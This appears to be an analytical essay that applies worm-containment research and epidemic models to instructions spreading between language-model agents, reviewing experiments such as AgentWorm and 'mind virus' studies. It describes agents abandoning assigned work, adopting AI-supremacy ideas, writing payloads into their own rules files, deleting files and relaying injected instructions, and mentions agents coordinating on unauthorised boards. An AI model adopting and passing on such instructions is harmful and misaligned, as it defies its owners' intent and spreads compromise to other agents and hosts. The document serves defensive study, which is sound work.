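# Computer worm containment techniques as a model for limiting spread among AI agents

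## Computer worms, language-model agents and the comparison between them

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network without a person's help. The first worm to cause widespread trouble appeared in 1988. Larger outbreaks followed from 2001, and by about 2005 network security researchers had developed techniques for slowing or stopping them. A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can read, write, send messages and act. Many agents now exchange messages with one another, and experimenters have shown that an unwanted instruction can spread from agent to agent through those messages. Some security researchers also call this a worm, which raises the question of how much the older techniques would help against it.

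The comparison has limits. A worm usually enters a machine through a software flaw, while an unwanted instruction enters an agent because the agent reads and adopts it. An objection raised after the 1988 worm outbreak is also relevant. Two analysts had insisted on calling the program a virus and defended the choice with distinctions from biology. In *The Internet Worm Incident*, Spafford (1991) objected that terms from another discipline are often more complex than the borrower imagines, and that maintaining the analogy can then take considerable effort. Worm researchers had already borrowed from epidemiology, so applying their work to agents adds a second analogy to the first.

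### How a worm works

A worm finds a target machine, exploits a flaw that lets it run code there, copies itself across, and starts again from the new machine. Each infection therefore adds another machine that searches for targets.

The Morris worm, named after its author, Robert T. Morris, began to spread on the evening of 2 November 1988. It found targets by reading the infected machine's files, which listed other computers and recorded which of them the machine trusted. This trust was often mutual, so a listed computer might let the worm in without a password. If that failed, the worm tried to exploit flaws in two common programs. One was a mail program with a debugging option that many sites left switched on. The other answered requests for information about users, and set aside 512 bytes of memory for each request without checking its length. The worm sent 536 bytes, and the excess overwrote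 the part of memory that determined what the machine would run next, so the machine ran text that the program should have handled as a query. The worm used any of these openings to send a 99-line starter program, which fetched the rest of the worm and began searching for more targets.

Spafford estimated that the worm affected less than 5% of the machines on a network of just over 60,000. *Computer Security* (1989), a review by the GAO, the audit office of the United States Congress, gives a higher figure of up to 6,000 computers. Programmers at Berkeley had a first set of countermeasures ready within twelve hours, but the fix was slow to reach some sites because they had cut themselves off from the network for safety. At Purdue, the worm used another route to reinfect machines on which only the mail program had been repaired. Once a site had closed both holes, the worm could return only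 from an infected computer that the site trusted, an exception recorded in *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989).

Code Red, which spread in July 2001, had a simpler design. It attacked a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, for which Microsoft had published a patch on 26 June. Every copy of the first version generated the same list of random addresses to attack, so the copies kept probing machines that others had already tried. On 19 July a version appeared in which each copy generated its own list. Moore, Shannon and Brown, in *Code-Red*, counted more than 359,000 infected machines in under 14 hours. The worm lived only in memory, so restarting a machine removed it, but the flaw remained and the machine could be reinfected as soon as it came back online. So many infected machines were probing the network that day that the worm reached some computers while their owners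 were installing the patch.

The Slammer worm, which began spreading on 25 January 2003, fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes. An infected machine could send out copies as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Here too, a patch had existed for months. Many network operators began blocking the worm's traffic within the hour, which relieved congestion but prevented almost no infections. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against worms this fast have to work automatically, since no administrator could respond in time.

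### How an agent works

An agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model's context is the text it has available when it produces its next output. A surrounding program, usually called a framework, assembles that context. The context normally begins with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever built or runs the agent. It then includes the owner's requests, the results of earlier actions, and any documents, web pages or messages the agent has fetched.

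The model itself can only generate text. It becomes an agent when the framework gives it tools, such as a command line, a file editor, a web browser or a messaging account, and runs it in a loop. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, the framework carries out the request, adds the result to the context and runs the model again.

An agent starts each new session with a fresh context, so anything it should remember must be stored outside the model. Frameworks do this with persistent files, which the agent writes and the framework loads into its context in later sessions. These files may hold notes on past work, rules of procedure, or a description of the agent's character.

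OpenClaw, an open-source framework with more than 40,000 active instances in April 2026 according to the project's own telemetry, is a good example because so much of it is open to inspection. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its design while testing an attack on it. Each agent has a folder of plain text files containing its personality and values, its operating rules, and what it has learned. The framework loads these files into the system prompt without checking who wrote them or whether anyone has changed them. Add-on packages, or "skills", come from a public marketplace where any user may publish after an automated malware scan. The agent can run commands on its host and communicate over more than 50 messaging platforms, and some agents also post on Moltbook, a social network built for them. By default, tool calls run with no check beyond the model's own judgement,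 though owners can switch on approval lists and other restrictions.

Suppose an owner asks such an agent to follow a group chat and reply when it can be useful. The framework loads the personality file, the rules and the notes, then adds the latest chat messages, which come from people the owner knows, strangers and other agents. The model receives all of this as one stream of text, in which a stranger's message may appear a few hundred words below the owner's rules.

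### Why a message can act as an instruction

Prompt injection exploits this arrangement. The attacker places text where a model will read it, worded so that the model follows it as an instruction instead of treating it as material to work on. The attacker may write to the model directly, or may leave the text in a web page, an email or a shared document for an agent to fetch. Security researchers call the second form indirect prompt injection, and a message from one agent to another can easily carry it.

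The weakness resembles the flaw that the overlong query exploited in 1988. In both cases, the system takes in something as data and ends up following it as instructions. But the programmers at Berkeley could repair their flaw because data and instructions were clearly separate, and one program had failed to enforce that separation. A model's context has no such separation. Text from the owner, the framework and strangers is all in ordinary language, and all of it influences what the model produces next.

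Developers mark where each party's text begins and train models to give the system prompt more weight than a passing message. This training evidently has some effect, since the five models that Zhang and colleagues tested differed sharply in what they would go along with. Zhang and colleagues' claim that messages from any participant in a channel carry equal weight is therefore too strong as an account of behaviour, though it is fair as an account of the architecture. Still, training produces only a tendency, which can fail when a message is worded differently. Developers also cannot simply teach a model to ignore every instruction it finds in the material it reads, because an agent has to follow the steps in a manual and respond to a colleague's request to be of much use.

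### The two cycles side by side

In the vocabulary of computer worms, an agent is infected if it has adopted an unwanted behaviour and tends to pass it on. The payload is the code or text it passes on, which causes the behaviour. Each transmission to a new agent is a hop. Some agents are only carriers, meaning they forward the payload without performing its harmful action.

| Stage | Worm | Behaviour that spreads between agents |
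|---|---|---|
| Target | Random addresses (Code Red, Slammer) or lists on the infected machine (Morris) | Parties the agent already shares a chat, forum, mailbox or file with |
| Entry | A software flaw, or a login that the target trusts | The recipient reads a text and acts on it |
| Persistence | In memory until a restart, or on disk | In the context until the session ends, or in a persistent file |
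| Copying | Normally an exact copy | Often a rewording by the model, which may lose something; exact if the agent passes on a link or file |
| Speed | Minutes to hours for a whole population, depending on the network and the method of search | Depends on how often agents read and answer one another |
| Repair | Remove the program and patch the flaw | Clear the context and clean the persistent files; no patch closes the entry completely |

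Computer worms and language-model agents are most alike in how infections persist. Restarting an agent clears a payload held only in its context, much as rebooting a web server clears Code Red from memory, but the next contact can reinfect either one. If the payload has reached a persistent file, restarting the agent does not help, because the framework loads the file again.

Computer worms and those that spread among language-model agents differ most in how they gain entry, at least if Code Red and Slammer are the standard, but other worms are a closer match. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) classifies worms by how they find targets, how they travel and what activates them, and it covers worms that need no software flaw. The email worms Melissa and ILOVEYOU relied on persuading someone to open an attachment. Weaver and colleagues rank this as the slowest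 way to activate a worm, because it has to wait for a person. They also describe "contagion" worms, which do not search for victims and travel inside normal communication, so their traffic does not stand out.

A message that spreads between agents has to persuade its reader, as Melissa's emails did, and it moves through conversations that would happen anyway. But the reader is a program that may answer within seconds at any hour, so the delay that slowed email worms need not apply. This combination is a problem for any defence that relies on detecting unusual traffic, as much of the worm research did.

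The Morris worm's use of trusted logins is another close parallel. The login feature worked as its designers intended, and Spafford observed that people kept using it despite a record of break-ins because it was so convenient. Much the same is true of an agent that accepts other agents' messages without checking them.

### Two meanings of "AI worm"

People use the phrase "AI worm" for two things. One is malicious software that uses a language model to attack computers. In a preprint of June 2026, researchers demonstrated a worm that ran freely downloadable models on the machines it had taken over and used them to devise a separate attack for each new target. The targets were ordinary computers with ordinary security weaknesses, and they didn't need to be running an agent. Such software is still a worm in the old sense, a program that copies itself over a network.

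The other is behaviour that spreads between agents because each one reads and adopts it. AgentWorm belongs in this category despite its name. This behaviour can spread without a conventional software flaw in any computer along the way, and what spreads may be only a paragraph of plain English. Both kinds of spread can occur together, since an infected agent with command-line access can run whatever programs its host allows. But they require different defences, and the value of worm containment is uncertain for the second kind.

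### The five techniques and what it means to transfer

*Internet Quarantine*, by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, borrows from epidemiology the idea that an outbreak depends mainly on how vulnerable the population is, how long each case stays infectious and how fast the infection spreads. Each of the five techniques relevant here affects at least one of these factors.

Throttling slows transmission by limiting how fast a machine can contact others it has not contacted recently. It works on the assumption that an infected machine tries many new addresses quickly, which a healthy one rarely does. Segmentation divides a network into parts between which little or nothing can pass, to keep an outbreak in one part from spreading to the others. Automated quarantine cuts off a machine suspected of infection. Because detectors raise false alarms, *Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic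 Quarantine Defense* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2003) proposed isolating a machine at the first suspicious sign and releasing it automatically a short time later, even if no one had inspected it.

Immunization makes members of a population resistant before exposure. Patching is one form of it, and removes the flaw that a worm exploits. An agent could be immunized with a filter, an instruction or further training. Software diversity limits spread because a worm written for one program cannot infect a machine that runs a different one. A population whose members all run the same software or the same model is called a monoculture, and its members share the same weaknesses.

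One of these techniques can transfer to agents only if three conditions hold. First, the same means of control must exist. A throttle, for instance, needs some point where an agent's outgoing messages pass through and someone can hold them back. Second, it must be possible to measure the control's effect, which for a throttle means telling new contacts from established ones and comparing the spread with and without the limit. Third, the agents must still be able to do the work for which their owners connected them.

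The last condition is easy to neglect after a scare. Spafford expected some people to respond to the 1988 worm by restricting communication or promoting a variety of incompatible software, and he opposed both. People across the country had used the same network that carried the worm to share their findings and distribute fixes.

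## How fast a worm spreads and what containment must achieve

Whether a containment technique stops an outbreak or only slows it depends on how quickly each infected machine finds new victims and how long it stays infected. Worm researchers estimated these quantities for Code Red and calculated how quickly a defence would have had to act. The same calculation is possible for AI agents, although most of its inputs are still guesses.

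### Growth without a defence

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, modelled Code Red with the logistic equation, which describes an epidemic in which any member of a population is equally likely to infect any other. The equation needs three symbols:

- N is the number of vulnerable machines.
- i is the fraction of them that the worm has infected at time t.
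- β is the number of victims that one infected machine finds per hour at the start, when nearly every vulnerable machine is still uninfected.

At any moment there are Ni infected machines. Each one finds β vulnerable machines per hour, but a fraction i of those already carry the worm, so only β(1 − i) of the finds produce a new infection. Over a short time dt, the number of infected machines therefore grows by Ni × β(1 − i) × dt. Dividing by N gives the logistic equation:

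di/dt = βi(1 − i)

Its solution is i = e^(β(t − T)) / (1 + e^(β(t − T))), where T is the time at which the worm has infected half the vulnerable machines. Early on, 1 − i is close to 1 and growth is exponential, with a doubling time of about 0.69/β hours. Later, more and more of the worm's probes reach machines that are already infected, and the curve flattens.

For a worm that picks addresses at random, β follows from the worm's design and the size of its target population. The Internet in 2001 had 2^32 possible addresses, about 4.3 billion. If an infected machine sends r probes per hour, each probe reaches a vulnerable machine with probability N/2^32, so β = rN/2^32.

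In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red with 360,000 vulnerable machines and 10 probes per second. One probe in about 11,900 then hits a vulnerable machine, so an infected machine finds a victim roughly every 20 minutes, and β is about 3 per hour. Starting from a single infected machine, the equation gives this course:

| Share of vulnerable machines infected | Time since release |
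|---|---|
| 1% | 2 h 43 min |
| 10% | 3 h 31 min |
| 50% | 4 h 14 min |
| 90% | 4 h 58 min |

The worm takes more than half of the five hours to reach 1% of machines. It then goes from 10% to 90% in under an hour and a half. A defender who waits until the outbreak is obvious has used up most of the available time.

The real worm was somewhat slower. Staniford and colleagues fitted the equation to the hourly number of probes that reached one organisation, the Chemical Abstracts Service, and obtained a β of 1.8 per hour. Code Red switched itself off at midnight and became active again on 1 August, when the same fit gave about 0.7. The program had not changed, so the number of vulnerable machines must have fallen to a little under 40% of its earlier level. Patching had slowed the spread even among unpatched machines, because each probe was less likely to find a vulnerable one.

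### Recovery and the reproduction number

In the logistic model an infected machine stays infected, so every outbreak ends with the whole population infected. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, showed that this overstates the worm's spread on 19 July. People patched machines, filtered the worm's traffic and disconnected networks that day, and the worm slowed its own spread by congesting some routers. In a model with both effects, about 60% of the susceptible servers online were infected at 19:00 UTC, whereas Staniford and colleagues had judged the worm to be close to saturation at that time. The model also reproduced the fall in probing over the last few hours before the worm switched itself off, which a logistic curve cannot do. Both models describe the early hours well, which is when a defence has to act.

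To include recovery, let γ be the rate at which infected machines stop being infectious because someone cleans them or cuts them off. If s is the fraction of machines still susceptible, the infected fraction i changes at the rate βsi − γi, so it grows only while s is larger than γ/β.

At the start of an outbreak, an infected machine infects β others per hour and stays infectious for 1/γ hours on average, so it infects an average of β/γ others in total. This is the reproduction number, R₀, the average number of new infections that one infected member causes in a wholly susceptible population. An outbreak can grow if R₀ is above 1. If R₀ is below 1, each generation of infections is smaller than the one before, and the outbreak dies out.

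With the fitted β of 1.8 per hour, R₀ falls below 1 only if machines stay infectious for less than 33 minutes on average. A machine that stayed infectious for a day would infect about 43 others in the early phase. Earlier work on computer viruses, which spread at the pace of people exchanging disks and files, found that modest defences could hold infection below the threshold. Moore and colleagues thought most of that work did not apply to worms, which spread orders of magnitude faster while people clean machines no faster than before.

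Spread also depends on whether a recovered machine can be reinfected. In one family of models it becomes immune, and in another, called SIS (susceptible–infected–susceptible), it can catch the same infection again at once. Zou and colleagues rejected the SIS model for worms because an owner who has patched a machine has usually closed the flaw. The model suits agents better because cleaning an agent leaves it as vulnerable to the next malicious message as it was before.

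### Reaction time, strategy and deployment

Moore and colleagues considered prevention, treatment and containment. Prevention reduces the number of vulnerable machines through better and more varied software. They supported research on this but expected widespread flaws to persist. Treatment, which means disinfecting and patching machines during an outbreak, was too slow. After Code Red, it took sixteen days for most machines to be patched, and thousands were still vulnerable after six weeks.

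The remaining approach, containment, blocks traffic between infected and uninfected machines. Moore and colleagues thought it the most promising because software can recognise a worm's traffic without analysing the flaw the worm exploits, so the response can be automatic. Containment can also run inside the network, without being installed on every machine.

"Internet Quarantine: Requirements for Containing Self-Propagating Code" describes any containment system by its reaction time, its strategy and the extent of its deployment. Reaction time is the time needed to detect the worm, tell every participant and switch on the block. The paper compares two strategies. Address blacklisting drops all traffic from machines on a list of known infected addresses. Content filtering drops any packet that contains a known signature of the worm, whoever sent it.

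The first simulations assumed that every uninfected machine took part in containment. Moore and colleagues counted a defence as fully effective if it kept infections to 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours, because they estimated that specialists would need at least that long to prepare a treatment. They also required the defence to succeed in 95% of simulated outbreaks, because luck in the first few probes makes some outbreaks much faster than others. Without a defence, the worm had infected an average of 55% of machines after four hours, but at least 80% in the worst 5% of outbreaks.

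Blacklisting met the standard only with a reaction time under 20 minutes. In the worked example above, each infected machine finds a victim about every 20 minutes and can spread the worm until its address is blacklisted, so a faster reaction keeps the reproduction number below 1. With a reaction time of two hours, the worm infected every vulnerable machine within the day.

Defenders using content filtering had about two hours to react. One signature blocks every copy of the worm, so they have to react only once, before the worm has reached 1% of its targets. But this works only if all copies look alike. If a worm rewrites itself for each victim, as Moore and colleagues noted, every copy could need its own signature, and filtering would do no better than blacklisting.

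The same would hold for a filter that looks for a payload's exact wording if agents reword the payload at each hop. One signature could still stop a fixed link or an add-on package everywhere.

Faster worms leave less time to react under either strategy. At 100 probes per second, holding infections to 10% required reacting within 3 minutes with blacklisting or 18 minutes with filtering. At 1,000 probes per second, even filtering had to take effect within 2 minutes.

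Moore and colleagues then modeled containment with only some networks taking part. They built a map of the Internet from routing data for the day of the outbreak, placed on it about 339,000 of the machines that Code Red had infected, and tested filtering with a two-hour reaction time. When customer networks filtered traffic at their borders in 75% of the networks that make up the Internet, the worm still infected more than 25% of vulnerable machines in a day. Filtering by the 40 best-connected networks, mostly large Internet providers, kept infections below 5%. Large providers carry other networks' traffic as well as their own, and the top ten alone were on almost 90% of the paths between vulnerable machines.

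Filtering by the top 100 providers covered 99.7% of the paths between networks but could not contain a fast worm. A worm sending 100 probes per second still reached at least 18% of vulnerable machines, no matter how quickly the providers turned on their filters. An infected machine behind a filter keeps probing, and at that rate it soon finds the unblocked paths.

Moore and colleagues concluded that containment had to be automatic, start within minutes and cover nearly every path, and they called building such a system daunting. The simulations suggest that where a defence sits matters more than how many parties adopt it. Agents also have large carriers, such as shared messaging platforms and add-on marketplaces. A control there would cover more contacts than the same control on scattered agents.

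### The reproduction number for agents

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies the reproduction number to agents. The paper came from Tencent's Zhuque Lab after reports that OpenAI's agents had coordinated through unauthorised message boards. The spread it describes can start without an attacker. One agent accidentally drifts into a prohibited strategy, other agents read its work, and some of them continue it.

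The chance that a first deviation occurs is separate from the spread that follows. If each decision carries an independent one-in-100,000 risk of a deviation, the probability of at least one deviation in 100,000 decisions is about 63%. Training that makes deviations rarer reduces the number of outbreaks that start but not R₀, which depends only on what happens after the first case.

Suppose an infected agent hands material to others at a rate λ and recovers, or someone isolates it, at a rate γ. It then makes d = λ/γ handoffs while infected. If each recipient adopts the behaviour with probability q, the reproduction number is

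R₀ = dq

This is the worm formula β/γ, with β split into the rate of contact and the chance that a contact succeeds. When a randomly scanning worm's probe reaches an uninfected vulnerable machine, it nearly always infects it. For an agent, the chance of success depends on which model receives the message and how the message is worded.

When agents in a population run several different models, an average is not enough to describe how an infection spreads. *Mathematical epidemiology* explains that when groups differ in susceptibility, infections within and between them must be counted separately. Wu and colleagues do this with a next-generation matrix, a table in which each entry gives the number of new infections that an infected agent of one type causes among agents of the same or another type. The reproduction number is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which infections multiply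 per generation once the mix of types among infected agents has settled.

An invented example shows why this matters. Let half the agents run a compliant model that adopts a payload 40% of the time, and half a resistant model that adopts it 5% of the time. Each infected agent makes four handoffs, three to agents of its own type and one to the other type. The average adoption probability is 22.5%, and four handoffs at that rate give 0.9 new infections, so the outbreak should die out. The matrix is

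| New infections among | Caused by one compliant agent | Caused by one resistant agent |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant agents | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Resistant agents | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Its largest eigenvalue is about 1.22, so the outbreak grows. The compliant agents sustain it among themselves, and the average conceals this.

Wu and colleagues also give the expected size of an outbreak when R₀ is below 1. With a single type of agent, it is 1/(1 − R₀), counting the first case. At an R₀ of 0.5, the expected outbreak is two infected agents, and at 0.9 it is ten. A defence that brings R₀ just under 1 prevents runaway growth, but accidental deviations can still cause many infections if they are frequent.

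None of this yet gives a value of R₀ for a real system. Wu and colleagues tested whether an agent would continue unsafe work placed in its context, which covers a single handoff. They did not measure contact rates, recovery rates or onward transmission, and they warn against inferring R₀ from their results.

### When an outbreak among agents dies out

Zhang and colleagues projected how AgentWorm might spread through 40,000 OpenClaw agents. In each interaction cycle, an infected agent contacts k peers and infects each susceptible one with probability q. Operators or automated tools then clean a share γ of the infected agents, but cleaned agents can be infected again. For q, they used the attack success rates from their laboratory tests, which ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 across five models and averaged 0.63.

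With k = 5 and 5% of infections cleaned per cycle, infection settles at 95–97% of the population, depending on the model. With half of all infections cleaned per cycle, it settles at 37–58%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that cleaning up more often cannot by itself keep the whole ecosystem from being compromised.

Their own equations allow a more exact answer. They convert the per-cycle quantities into a growth rate, ln(1 + kq), and a recovery rate, −ln(1 − γ), and infection persists if the first is larger. The outbreak dies out if

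ln(1 + kq) < −ln(1 − γ)

Removing the logarithms gives 1 + kq < 1/(1 − γ), and therefore

**kq < γ/(1 − γ)**

Zhang and colleagues do not state this condition. It and the figures derived from it here are new calculations based on their model. The condition can also be explained without logarithms. One infected agent becomes 1 + kq infected agents during a cycle, and clean-up leaves a share 1 − γ of them infected. The outbreak shrinks if the product, (1 + kq)(1 − γ), is below 1.

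At q = 0.63 and 5% clean-up, k must stay below about 0.08, or one contact every twelve cycles. Agents could hardly work together under that limit, so it fails the requirement that they remain useful to their owners. At 50% clean-up, k can rise to about 1.6. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' curve for k = 1, where infection dies out at 50% clean-up.

Each of the five containment techniques acts mainly on one term of the condition. The table starts from k = 5, q = 0.63 and γ = 0.5, and shows how much each term would have to change if the other two stayed the same.

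| Technique | Term | Change needed to end the outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Throttling, segmentation | k, peers contacted per cycle | From 5 to below 1.6 |
| Quarantine | γ, share of infections removed per cycle | From 0.5 to above 0.76 |
| Immunization, diversity | q, infection probability per contact | From 0.63 to below 0.2 |

In this model, clean-up alone can end the outbreak if it removes more than about three quarters of infections in every cycle. Whether that is feasible depends on how long a cycle lasts, which Zhang and colleagues don't specify. With these values of k and q, an infected agent causes its first new infection after about a third of a cycle on average, which corresponds to the 20 minutes for Code Red. That leaves between seven and eight hours for quarantine if a cycle is a day, and about three minutes if it is ten minutes.

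Immunization does not have to reach every agent. If it fully protects the agents it reaches and has no effect on the rest, it has to cover about 68% of agents at 50% clean-up and 98% at 5% clean-up.

The terms multiply, so partial measures that would each fail alone can work together. At 50% clean-up, kq has to be below 1 for the outbreak to die out. Halving either k, from 5 to 2.5, or q leaves kq at about 1.6, but halving both reduces it to about 0.8. Containing an outbreak among agents may therefore not need the near-total coverage that containing a fast worm required, provided the agents' contact rate is modest and several defences operate together.

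Zhang and colleagues label the curves in their projection with "R₀" values, such as 4.2 for the most compliant model, but these are values of kq, the number of new infections per cycle. An agent that goes uncleaned for twenty cycles keeps infecting others throughout. Over its whole infectious life, an agent causes kq(1 − γ)/γ new infections that outlast their first clean-up. With the average q and five peers, that is about 60 at 5% clean-up and about 3 at 50%. An outbreak can therefore grow even when the per-cycle value is well below 1.

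### How much the inputs can bear

The value k = 5 is an assumption that Zhang and colleagues call conservative, but they cite no measurement of how many peers an OpenClaw agent meets. Moderate clean-up would end the outbreak if the true figure were 1, but hardly any single measure would end it if the figure were 20.

The infection probability comes from tests in an isolated network, where the agents had little else to process. Zhang and colleagues expect lower rates in real use, because busy channels would dilute the payload, people might notice a strange request, and some owners change the default settings. Their rate also counts an infection as successful if any of up to three attempts worked. The average across the five models is 0.46 on first attempts alone.

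The measurement can also err in the opposite direction, by understating spread. Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the infected agent executed the harmful command, but a carrier spreads the payload without doing that. When they blocked the commands, the overall success rate fell to zero, yet agents still passed the payload on in 70% of trials. Using zero for q in the formula would wrongly suggest that no outbreak was possible. Instead, q should be the probability that a contact turns the recipient into a spreader, whether or not the recipient does any harm itself.

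The projection also assumes uniform mixing, meaning that every agent has the same number of contacts and meets others at random. This was nearly true for worms that generated random addresses. But agents share particular chats, forums and files, and an experiment suggests that transmission among them is very uneven. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) traced infections that language-model agents picked up from material other agents had written, and found that a few agents caused most of them. The three most infectious directly infected 19, 16 and 12 others.

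In the same experiment, the typical gap between an agent's infection and the infections it caused was ten time steps, regardless of which model the agents ran. The gap depended mainly on how often the schedule gave each agent a turn. Both results favour the defender somewhat. Whoever runs the schedule can slow an outbreak by giving agents fewer turns, without knowing what the payload looks like, and limiting the few agents with the widest readership may achieve more than spreading the same limit evenly over all agents.

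## Evidence that behaviour spreads between agents

Every projection in the previous section depends on q, the chance that contact with an infected agent infects the recipient. Almost all estimates of q come from laboratory experiments, in which researchers choose the payload, the agents and the conditions of contact. Since 2024 these experiments have moved from simplified simulations to agent software that people use. Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory, from the archive of a social network for agents and from an attack in July 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined without being told to.

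### The first demonstrations (2024)

Three papers from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest, because the systems they attacked were much simpler than current agents. *Agent Smith*, by Gu and colleagues, simulated a population of agents that could process images. A doctored image placed in one agent's memory spread as the agents met in pairs. The image was a jailbreak, an input that makes a model ignore its safety training. *Here Comes the AI Worm*, by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, introduced Morris II, named after the worm of 1988. It spread between email assistants that searched earlier messages before writing a reply, so a poisoned email among those messages could be copied into an outgoing one. *Prompt Infection*, by Lee and Tiwari, described a similar attack using text that agents sent to one another.

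Zhang and colleagues describe the setting of Morris II as a toy. The poisoned email never gained lasting control of an assistant, and it stopped spreading once the assistant's searches no longer retrieved it. Zhang and colleagues have a reason to stress how their own work differs, but *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about all three papers. The attacks relied on memory systems that stored incoming text or images unchanged, so the surrounding software did the copying. They therefore didn't show whether an agent that could refuse would adopt a behaviour and pass it on.

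### A worm in working agent software

Zhang and colleagues used AgentWorm, first released as ClawWorm, to test whether behaviour spreads between agents running unmodified OpenClaw. They ran several agents on one computer in an isolated network. The agents shared no files and could reach one another only through a simulated chat channel.

The attacker's message convinces the agent that certain changes to its operating rules are routine setup. The agent then uses its ordinary file-editing tool to write the payload into the file that holds those rules. It adds one part to the steps it carries out at the start of every session, and this part causes the harmful action. It adds another part to its rules for talking to others, which makes it pass the payload on whenever it speaks in a shared channel.

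The payload could reach an agent through a link to a web page the attacker controls, an add-on package from the public marketplace, or text placed directly in a chat message. Zhang and colleagues combined each of these three routes with three harmful actions: collecting information about the host computer, wasting its resources, and fetching further orders from the attacker. They ran each of the nine combinations 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials.

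A trial counted as a success only if the infection completed all three stages of its cycle: the payload was in the rules file, the harmful action left a trace on disk after a restart, and the agent included the payload in its answer to an ordinary message in a new channel. The 63% average in the previous section uses this standard. The success rate was 84% for MiniMax-M2.5, 78% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 56% for both GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super, and 40% for Kimi-K2.5.

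These trials ended when the newly infected agent sent the payload, whether or not another agent became infected. Zhang and colleagues ran another 90 chains of up to five hops to see how far an infection would travel.

| Route | Success in the main trials, all five models | Mean chain length, up to five hops | Success per hop in the chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 51% | 4.1 | 86% |
| Add-on package | 82% | 4.8 | 96% |
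| Chat message | 55% | 3.0 | 74% |

If each hop succeeds independently at these rates, an add-on package gets through five hops about 82% of the time and a chat message about 22%. The messages became somewhat less effective as each model reworded them. However, the two sets of success rates are not directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues do not say which model they used in the chains, but their default was MiniMax-M2.5, the most compliant of the five. Chains of Kimi-K2.5 agents would presumably be shorter.

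The add-on route often worked even on models that resisted the other two. It succeeded against GLM-5 in 90% of trials, compared with 39% for each of the others. Part of the gap may be because the researchers installed the add-on packages beforehand, so the test may have missed some of the caution an agent would show when deciding whether to install one.

What the payload does clearly affects the success rate for some models, although Zhang and colleagues also claim that it makes no difference. When the payload came by chat message, GLM-5 completed the cycle in 62% of trials if the action was to collect information, but in only 16% if it was to take orders from an outside address. Their averages for the three harmful actions are closer together, at 69%, 62% and 57%, and loosely support the claim.

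In 90 further trials, the researchers restarted each infected agent five times, and the payload was still in the rules file after every restart. The harmful action ran again after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route. At least for the model in this test, any recovery (the rate γ in the earlier formulas) would therefore have to come from operators or outside tools.

Zhang and colleagues also adapted the attack to Hermes Agent, a framework with a separate codebase, where it succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the add-on route on OpenClaw with the same model. Hermes scans packages before installing them and loads their full text only when the agent needs it, which evidently slowed the worm without stopping it.

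### Spread by persuasion

AgentWorm's payload is disguised as a configuration change. Papadopoulos and colleagues, who worked at or with the AI company Anthropic, wanted to know whether agents would also pass on a belief or habit because another agent had talked them into it. They call such an idea a mind virus.

It is hard to predict which wording will spread, so the researchers used trial and error. A language model, Kimi K2.5, wrote variations on a set of candidate texts. The researchers tried each variation on test agents and used the texts that spread best as the basis for the next round. A search might take nine rounds or more. They chose Kimi because Anthropic's Claude models refused to write such texts. The published infection rates therefore describe texts already selected for how well they spread, and a text written in one attempt would probably spread less.

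#### A team of six coding agents

In the first set-up, six agents shared a workspace and a queue of programming tasks. The researchers gave one of them a system prompt containing the payload and let it only send messages. The other five worked normally, with files, a command line and a private memory file. After 30 turns, they were warned that their context was about to be wiped and that they could write down whatever mattered to them. A language model then read each memory file and scored it from 0 to 3. Only a 3, which meant the agent clearly advocated the idea, counted as an infection.

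Two of the four ideas, whale welfare and AI welfare, were mostly benign. The other two were the supremacy of one country over the rest and the supremacy of AI over humans. The benign ideas spread among agents running every model tested, except in one case where DeepSeek V3.2 did not write to its memory file, which the researchers attributed mainly to a lack of capability. AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4.

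Infection changed what the agents did as well as what they wrote. In one run, Claude Haiku agents stopped their programming tasks and wrote code to translate whale sounds. In another, Gemini agents stopped their assigned work and wrote scripts to preserve the idea of AI supremacy. Agents with one of the two harmful ideas often discussed converting or excluding uninfected agents. More serious actions were rare. Agents sent a command to the system hosting them in only one trial in 20.

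The behaviour spread much less when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which would then have to infect the rest. In the fully connected team, most infections came directly from the first agent, which kept sending messages throughout. The experiment is good evidence that one persistent agent can redirect a team, but weaker evidence that an outbreak would continue without that agent.

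#### A chain of strangers

The second set-up tested onward spread more directly. The researchers paired two agents, each on its own computer, for a session of ten turns each in which they could exchange messages. They then wiped the context of the newly infected agents, so the payload could survive only in a persistent file, and paired these agents with new partners. Each agent had a memory file and an identity file with OpenClaw's default text. The framework loaded only the identity file into the system prompt.

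The researchers added four payloads, each calling for a specific action. One made the agent create a file advertising a cryptocurrency, and another secretly changed how the agent's programming tools labelled its work. A third made the agent delete files from a user's home directory, and the fourth made it run an installation script from an unknown source. All four spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. After a small drop at the second hop, the infection rate stayed roughly constant along the chain. Some agents inspected the installation script and did not run it, but those that still passed the instructions on were carriers.

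Whether an infection continued depended heavily on where the agent had stored the payload.

| Where the payload was stored | Share of infections | Infected the next agent | Infected agent failed to pass it on | Next agent did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Other files | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

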